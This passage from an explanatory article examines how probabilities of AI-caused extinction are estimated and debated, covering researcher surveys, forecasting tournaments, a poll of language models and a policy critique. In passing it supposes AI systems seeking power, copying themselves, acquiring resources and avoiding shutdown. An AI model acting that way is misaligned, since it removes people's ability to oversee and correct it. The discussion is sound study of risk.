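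| Mix answers at random, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The highest figure is more than 14 times the lowest, though both come from the same 42 people's answers and none of them changed their mind about AI. Bates was right that the spread deserves attention, but the headline combines the two choices that lower the answer most.

Bates also tried to address Yudkowsky's objection by merging some of the questions to leave four. The geometric mean hardly changed. But Bates merged them by multiplying answers people had already given, so the test can't show how they would have answered if asked only four questions. A search of the forums had found only one explicit model to use, Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that put new numbers into it. When readers complained that a chain of steps was the wrong structure, Bates answered that people who believe in many separate routes to disaster should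 publish a model of them.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, a forum writer who had just debated Liron Shapira tried a different structure. Shapira had listed 11 claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and argued that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one. The writer gave most of them a probability, often admitting to guesswork, and combined them in a flowchart, which produced a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

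The writer then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments are still going ahead. That gave 2.76%. These adjustments took up a small part of the essay but reduced the estimate by a factor of 11, so they affected it much more than the 11 claims did.

The arithmetic also contains a mistake. The writer called the three multipliers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another and apply to odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The factors probably overlap too, since superforecasters already know that earlier prophets of doom were wrong and that companies are still building AI. Using only the superforecasters'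 factor gives about 8%. Before starting, the writer believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and to their credit pointed out that a result in the middle of that range looked suspicious.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) trace how disasters could develop and which barriers would have to fail, but decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They distinguish four ways a disaster could start: AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, people misusing AI, failures inside organizations, and competition that rushes unsafe systems into use. They also separate extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent loss of human control.

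They object to multiplying the same factors in every case because each factor's importance varies. An AI system needs considerable autonomy to seize power, but one that obediently helps a terrorist needs very little. People could lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without a trillion-dollar disaster like the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive in remote places, which isn't necessary when arguing that people would lose control.

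This is a strong objection to using Carlsmith's 5% as a general p(doom), which he never claimed it was. But forecasters can still calculate a total by estimating each route separately and combining the results. For example, if the chances are 5% for power-seeking AI, 3% for misuse and 2% for everything else, and the routes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. Sienicki and Sienicki show which barriers matter on each route, but without probabilities, readers can't tell how much money or effort to put into preventing each one.

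### Using the parts without the total

titotal thinks that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. For the totals in these models, that is close to right. If each of six inputs is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of 2.7 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 11 if they all lean the same way. Nobody has a record of such calculations turning out well, and the choice of structure or average can matter as much as anything the forecaster believes about AI.

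The estimates for individual steps have been more useful than the totals. Carlsmith said he mainly hoped to make disagreement productive, and comparing his estimates with Soares's does narrow the gap between their totals, 5% and 77%, to a disagreement about what happens once powerful systems exist. In Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts had an average total of 29.6%, against 18.7% for the whole group. The step they differed on most was whether a misbehaving AI system would go on to overpower humanity, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%.

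This question explains a little more than half of the gap between the two totals, since putting the experts' 75.9% into the whole group's calculation raises the total to 24.9%. Bates thought it explained almost all of the gap, but missed that the experts were also more worried on most of the other questions. An outsider could find this out only because the essay printed a number for every step.

Even so, people may give a premise different probabilities without disagreeing about it. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect regulators to stop most dangerous AI systems. Anna counts this under Carlsmith's third premise, because a system that regulators would block isn't attractive to deploy. Ben counts it under the fourth, because he imagines regulators stepping in after deployment but before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. Their probabilities will differ on both premises, and they will have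 to explain their numbers to each other to discover that they expect the same thing to happen.

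## Surveys and tournaments on AI extinction

Few people who state a p(doom) calculate it step by step as Carlsmith did. Most published figures are answers to a question from a researcher or journalist. If the people answering have a settled belief about extinction, their answers should stay about the same when the researcher rewords the question, and should change after a discussion only if they have learned something. Several groups have checked this with AI researchers, champion forecasters and members of the public, and one researcher has put the question to language models.

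### Four versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Participants imagined machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each participant received one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

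| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the general question, in the second row, was 16.2%, far above the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

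The median estimate was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI but 5% for extinction from AI by any route, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Grace and her colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, and the medians are close. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Researchers also tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is 5% when 47% of them say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. A difference of four points between two groups of this size could be chance.

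The means are harder to reconcile. People who divided 100% among five outcomes gave the worst one 9% on average, while the average answer to the general question was 16.2%. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because people answering the five-outcome question had to assume that the machines will exist. Dividing up the 100% may remind people of the good outcomes, which are easy to forget when the question is only about extinction.

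The risk estimates didn't follow the news in any obvious way either. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers moved the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps ChatGPT reassured some researchers about how such systems behave. Many may also say "5%" simply to mean a small chance that deserves attention.

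Wording had a larger effect on the dates. Some participants gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined date was 2116 instead of 2047, and Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Anyone who estimates the risk of extinction within ten years needs some view of when dangerous AI will arrive, so wording may affect that estimate too.

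### Who answered

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the 2023 survey. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more eager to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research group AI Impacts, responds in the group's *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that her team offered payment, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about them also gave a median of 5%.

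That is a good answer to the charge that a few activists produced the result, but it doesn't show what the other 85% think. In the 2023 survey, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If 45% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. So a fairly modest difference between those who replied and those who didn't could change the headline figure, though it would take a far larger one to make the worry rare. Even if only one in five of those who didn't reply shared it, about a quarter of everyone contacted would still put the risk at 5% or more.

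Some of the known biases would instead lower the survey's estimate of extinction risk. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates. Women also replied less often, but expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

Grace's team published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, 10% of those contacted replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

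AI researchers' median p(doom) doubled, but with all three wordings combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Most of the apparent doubling comes from the same habit of answering in round numbers. The participants answered in December 2024, so they hadn't seen any systems released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues Grace's team uses to find participants.

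### Months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had months to argue and revise their forecasts, whereas a survey takes each person's answer once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, brought together superforecasters, specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and people who study existential risk in general. Participants first forecast privately, then discussed their forecasts with others from their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts. Because nobody could grade answers about 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

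Grace and colleagues give the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how far each median might shift with a different sample of similar people. They are wide for the AI experts because that sample was small, so "3%" is only a rough figure. All three expert medians are still at least five times as high as the superforecasters'.

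Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Most participants kept roughly their original views, even after reading the other side's arguments and being paid to answer them. The tournament estimates changed much less after debate than the survey answers did when the questions were reworded. The organisers were puzzled that the debate changed so little, since each group had some reason to defer to the other. The superforecasters had records of accuracy, though on short-term questions, and the experts knew more about the technology.

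The institute followed up in 2023 by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. It asked them to find out why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. One of the best was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the groups would expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. Most of the disagreement was about what happens later in the century.

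Over 1,000 years, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The median sceptic gave about a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or something comparably bad, against about 40% for the worried group. So most of the sceptics did think AI could be dangerous, but they expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. A participant in the original tournament had similarly remembered the dispute there as being about whether AI would transform the world this century.

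The study can't show how common each view is, because it included only 22 people, whom the institute chose for their opposing views. But it does show that asking about a single date can hide how much the two groups agree. If the organisers had asked only about 2100, the groups would have looked more than a hundred times further apart than they did when asked about the next 1,000 years.

The participants' single figures also leave out how unsure each person was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, in the institute's later panel on AI progress, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. The panel's questions covered topics such as electricity use and working hours. If the same split held for extinction, a list of one p(doom) per expert would show only about half of the uncertainty.

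### One chance in how many?

The most damaging evidence about elicited estimates comes from the institute's test on members of the public. Some college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI as an ordinary probability. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in" some number. The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

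No plausible news about AI would move a careful forecaster's estimate between 1 in 20 million and 5%. The two estimates also lead to opposite decisions, since a safety measure that is justified only if the risk is above 1% is well worth adopting at 5% and absurd at 1 in 20 million.

The test changed two things at once. The lightning example may have acted as an anchor, like the number on the rigged wheel of fortune, or the "1 in" format may have made very small chances easier to express. Either way, these people seem unlikely to have had a particular number in mind before they were asked. They probably thought extinction was unlikely and picked a figure that looked small on the scale in front of them.

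AI Impacts argues that this doesn't undermine the survey of researchers. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels she should give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. People who have thought more about the subject should have come across other low-probability risks, yet their median answer was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought less.

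The argument about whole numbers is convincing, but it assumes that the researcher has a precise belief and rounds it badly. If she has no belief more precise than "unlikely", the format could still determine the number she gives. Grace's team thinks researchers' technical training may protect them from this, which is plausible. Someone could easily test this by giving half of the next survey's participants the lightning example.

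Researchers can also change a number's meaning after people have given it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a probability. It corrected its report after a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, objected that the institute had never asked panelists for a probability. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but they would all put the chance of a majority for "rapid" at zero.

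### What reading and listening change

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Despite the title, he didn't collect probabilities. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that its makers can always turn it off. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

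Many participants didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that surviving and gaining resources would help systems with very different goals achieve them. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

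Ignorance may cause scepticism, as Field suggests, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn its safety jargon, and some of his participants were safety researchers recruited through a fellowship. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

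In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some people's estimates changed considerably within an hour. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven probability bands for extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

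Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The size of the change depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

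Newcomers had good reason to move most, since more of the arguments were new to them. But their confidence also rose the most, after an evening when the only invited speaker believed that AI would probably kill everyone. They might have moved the other way, and felt just as sure, after hearing a skeptic such as Yann LeCun.

The evidence has other gaps. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk. People who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody asked them again a month later. Someone who went from 41% to 59% would also count as unchanged, because both numbers fall in the same band. Only two of the ten experts changed bands, which could easily be chance.

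Taken with the tournament, though, the Harvard results suggest that people's estimates become steadier as they learn the arguments, but not necessarily closer together. Superforecasters and AI experts both knew the arguments well by the end of their tournament, and their estimates still differed by about a factor of eight.

### 241 language models

In November 2026, language models agreed more closely on the risk than human researchers had. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the survey's general question to 241 models from 33 developers and averaged each model's answers over five attempts. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

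Averaging five attempts made the models look a little more uniform than they were, because a model's answer often changes when someone repeats the question. But this effect can't explain why the models' spread was five times narrower than the humans'. The main question is whether the models agree because their estimates are sound or because their developers trained them on much the same text.

Agreement can't settle this by itself. If two models make the same mistake because they learned from the same articles, the mistake doesn't show up as a difference between them. A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. When n forecasts are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

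n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody knows the true correlation for extinction, but half would hardly be surprising for systems trained on overlapping copies of the internet.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' later training. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time. Answers from models released after early March 2026 were closer to one another than those from older models, which could reflect either better judgment or more shared training text.

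Two of his findings are harder to explain as copying. The most expensive models, which tend to be the most capable, gave estimates of around 13%, compared with 7% for the cheapest. When he let models reason for longer, their best estimates hardly changed, but their upper limits rose. Neither finding shows that the estimates reflect real information about the risk. Expensive models may have been trained on different text, and longer reasoning may include more of the scenarios that people have described online. Kauk suggests training a model without any published estimates and checking whether it still gives 10%. Someone could also give existing models the lightning example and ask for the risk as "1 in" some number. If their answers fell as far as the graduates' did, the 10% would look much more like a phrase picked up from their training text than an assessment of the danger.

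For now, the most practical concern is that people who ask a chatbot for its p(doom) will probably get an answer near 10% and may mistake it for a consensus among human researchers, who have never had one.

### What the verbal answers concealed

The survey answers are poor measurements of a settled belief, at least at a precision of a few percentage points, but collecting them has shown things that verbal answers did not.

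In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". More than half of the same survey's participants still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the first result doesn't show that most AI researchers dismiss the danger. Many seem to think that such an outcome is possible but that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

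Agreement with a statement can be just as misleading. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently agree with both if they think that the publicly quoted risk is 30%, that the true risk is 2%, and that 2% is high enough to worry about. But someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million could also agree with both, and Field's data can't distinguish between these two respondents.

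The tournament is the clearest case of numbers exposing a disagreement that words could have hidden. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, but both groups could have called it very unlikely and believed they agreed. The figures didn't explain the disagreement, but without them nobody would have had a reason to investigate it. The institute needed another study, with more questions and a longer time span, to trace much of the disagreement to different expectations about the speed of change.

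AI Impacts makes the more limited claim that its own survey disproved what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This requires only that many researchers mean something well above zero, even if an individual answer of 5% is neither accurate nor steady. Many did give answers well above zero under all four wordings in 2023, although nobody has yet tried the "1 in" format on AI researchers.

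## Whether anything can vouch for an extinction estimate

Surveys and tournaments record what people say about extinction, but a government that wants to use the answers also has to decide whether to believe them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) advise governments not to believe them. They don't mind p(doom) as an academic exercise, or private companies using it in their own plans, but they object to basing public policy on it.

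### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can cite past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgment.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. If an insurer picks a somewhat different set of drivers, the estimate might be 20% higher or lower, which is accurate enough for the business. Political events are harder to estimate, but forecasters can still compare a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can show whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

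Theory can support estimates of asteroid risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know roughly how impact frequency falls with asteroid size, so they can extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen hit the Earth. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. They also used physics to update the impact odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 almost daily. With AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments will respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

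The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. Superforecasters have good records, but those records are on elections, wars and economic figures. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

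Narayanan and Kapoor give good reason not to trust any particular figure, but their argument proves less than they want. The alien forecaster has no evidence, while people who worry about AI have arguments that others can examine, even if the arguments are weak. Forecasters also combine the three methods. Feynman, for example, counted failed rockets and then used judgment to adjust for better engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, an extinction estimate deserves a very wide margin of error but still contains some information.

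### Who owes the public an explanation

A government has to justify restricting people's freedom, because they can't ignore its rules the way they can ignore a racing tipster's odds. Narayanan and Kapoor think the justification shouldn't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The rule would hurt companies and researchers who rely on such models, and an official could justify it to them only by citing some forecasters' hunches.

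That is a strong reason not to base a law solely on a p(doom), but a weaker reason to leave AI companies alone. A government that lets them build superintelligence is also relying on a controversial belief, that the risk is small enough to accept, and the people who would die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to take that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern throughout the debate, with officials taking only a vague feeling from numbers that experts based on vague fears.

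But Khan's remark also supports asking officials for a number. If she had said only that she was a techno-optimist, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number to say how far their view was from hers. They write that her 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimism, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

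### Does unreliability favour doing nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader was willing to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought that they should also help if it is high.

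The essay partly anticipates this in a footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions, because those advocates use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom. The essay therefore discusses only reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. For instance, people drawn to AI research tend to believe it can change the world, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A burden of proof is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. An official who has heard only about biases that raise the estimates will probably adjust them down too far.

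Another reader imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years. No past case or theory would help much in predicting what they would do, but hardly anyone would advise governments to wait for a reference class before preparing.

Poor evidence usually widens the range of plausible risks in both directions. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 20% chance that the people who say 10% are right, and otherwise believes the risk is near zero. His own estimate is then 2%, which is high enough to justify any measure worth taking at a 1% risk. He may well reject an expensive measure that needs a higher risk to justify it, but he can't reject every measure just because he distrusts the forecasters.

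Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make forecasts about unusual events anyway, and that numbers make those forecasts easier to compare. In December 2021, one magazine reported that Russia probably wouldn't invade Ukraine. In late January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and in February a news site ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

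Hickman chose this example already knowing how it ended, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. They have much less evidence about AI extinction. Still, readers who followed the percentages in Hickman's example knew that the danger was growing, which the headlines left unclear.

### Can the world correct the number?

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* argues that a probability is useful only if people can check it against the world and correct it. It uses the example of John Graunt, a merchant who worked out from London's parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have caught the mistake by checking the same records. The essay's title comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a theory too far removed from evidence to refute.

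On this view, neither survival nor extinction could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. A forecaster could change her explanation from AI systems deceiving people to AI systems competing for resources, and raise her estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and no observation could show that she was wrong to do so. The writer accepts that a superforecaster's 17% estimate for a ceasefire is informative, because the superforecaster has a track record on hundreds of other events.

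The essay compares AI researchers to cardiologists who see the same scans and put a patient's chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The patient would be right not to trust any one of them, but she shouldn't conclude from their disagreement that her heart is fine.

The writer also uses Hájek's argument, from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), that the problem of choosing a reference class arises on every useful reading of probability, including degrees of belief. People usually think it affects only frequentists. Before Anna can form an opinion about AI extinction, she has to decide whether to think of it as a technology going wrong, a species dying out or a new kind of mind appearing, and each description suggests a different probability. She could avoid the problem by adopting any consistent probabilities she likes, but it would then be unclear why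 she should act on them.

Hájek's argument applies to any single event, so it counts equally against estimates that *Not Even Wrong* doesn't criticize, such as an insurer's estimate for a particular driver. The insurer can manage the difficulty because it has thousands of drivers. As *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* helps to explain, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for one prediction. P(doom) is hard to check because there is only one case, and Hájek's argument doesn't make it much harder. He concluded that people should treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of extinction given certain facts, as the basic kind. This is closer to advice to state assumptions than to advice to give no number.

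Events can also require a forecaster to revise a p(doom). Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which the first person considers 1% likely and the second 80%. After the attack, the first person's estimate rises to one in a thousand, while the second person's rises only to 10.2%, because she had largely expected it.

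The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand adds one in 100,000 to the risk today, ten times his starting estimate. If he started at one in a million, his estimate after the attack can't be higher than one in 10,000. The mistake is at least easy to find because Hickman gives numbers.

Events can therefore correct some of the inputs to a p(doom), such as a forecaster's beliefs about power grids, but they can't show how much a cyberattack should raise anyone's estimate of extinction. Cosmos Institute's essay calls research findings "proximate" estimates and extinction the "ultimate" one, and it is right that nobody has a tested model connecting them. It contrasts this with epidemiologists, who had such a model when they used hospital data to predict COVID deaths.

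The writer also says that a rough p(doom) shouldn't go into cost-benefit calculations at all. People should either treat the figure as casual and stop multiplying it by the value of the future, or hold it to a serious standard. This is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies a guess by an enormous loss and reports the result. But a rough figure can be good enough to compare with a decision threshold if the figure is far above or below it.

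### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that even a long track record on other rare events couldn't show that a forecaster overestimates how likely such events are. If that were true, nobody could ever detect a forecaster who says "1%" when the real chance is one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. The true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

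Their calculation gives F and G different events, so one of them may get more questions that are nearly certain, which are easier to score well on. This luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the luck cancels out, because F and G give identical answers, and get identical scores, on the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%.

The remaining questions decide the contest. Let p be the true probability, somewhere below 0.01. When the event happens, G's logarithmic score is better by ln(0.01/p), because she gave it the higher chance. When it doesn't happen, F's is better by ln((1 − p)/0.99), which is roughly 0.01 − p. Averaged over all values of p below 0.01, F gains about 0.0025 per question. The standard deviation, which measures how much the gain varies from question to question, is about 0.05. To be 95% sure that F is ahead after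 N questions, her expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total:

0.0025 × N = 1.645 × 0.05 × √N

This gives N = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)², or about 1,080. If the questions cover the full range of probabilities, only one in 100 is of this kind, so F needs about 108,000. Only the first row below comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the rest is this reference's own arithmetic:

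| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| Different for F and G, rough estimate | About 100 million |
| Different for F and G, fuller calculation | About 2 billion |
| The same for both, any probability | About 108,000 |
| The same for both, true probability below 1% | About 1,080 |

With the Brier score, the same method gives about 81,000 shared questions in place of a trillion.

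The result is easier to see by counting events. G says 1% on all 1,080 rare questions, so about 11 of the events should happen if she is right, but only about five do. With so few events, the formula's figure is a little too low. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400 rare questions, or 140,000 questions of all kinds, which is still about 700 times fewer than a hundred million.

Larger mistakes are easier to catch. If G keeps saying 1% about events whose true probability is one in a million, she will probably see none of them happen in 300 questions. That result would have less than a 5% chance if her 1% were right. Overestimates become hard to detect when both the estimate and the true probability are tiny. Catching someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million would take about 30,000 questions.

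Researchers have detected this kind of error. According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, which lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that extinction estimates are too high. But ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project often lost accuracy by giving probabilities too close to zero, so the bias isn't always upward.

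A thousand questions about rare events is a lot for one person. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes about 100 questions to distinguish ordinary forecasting skill from lucky guessing, and the Good Judgment Project took nine months to collect that many. Writing the questions is becoming easier, though. One automated system produced 1,499 usable questions from 2,500 texts and topics. The events would also have to be fairly independent, since forecasts on a thousand questions about the same war might all be wrong together.

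The main obstacle is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI. F could have a perfect record on volcanic eruptions, bank failures and assassinations, all of which have happened before, and still have no idea how a superintelligent system would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection too, and the arithmetic doesn't answer it. The objection applies less to bad records than to good ones, so a track record could discredit an extinction estimate more easily than support one. If G has said 1% a thousand times about things that almost never happen, she probably uses "1%" for anything she finds unlikely, and there is little reason to think she drops the habit for AI.

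Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic penalty for a mistaken 0% is infinite, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting her average, which for Anna is 2.55%. They concede this in a footnote, though they suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. Anna still needs the average to make decisions.

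### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Hickman suggested watching who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run, and trusting them less about the long run. The 2022 tournament offers a small test, because its participants also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

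| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

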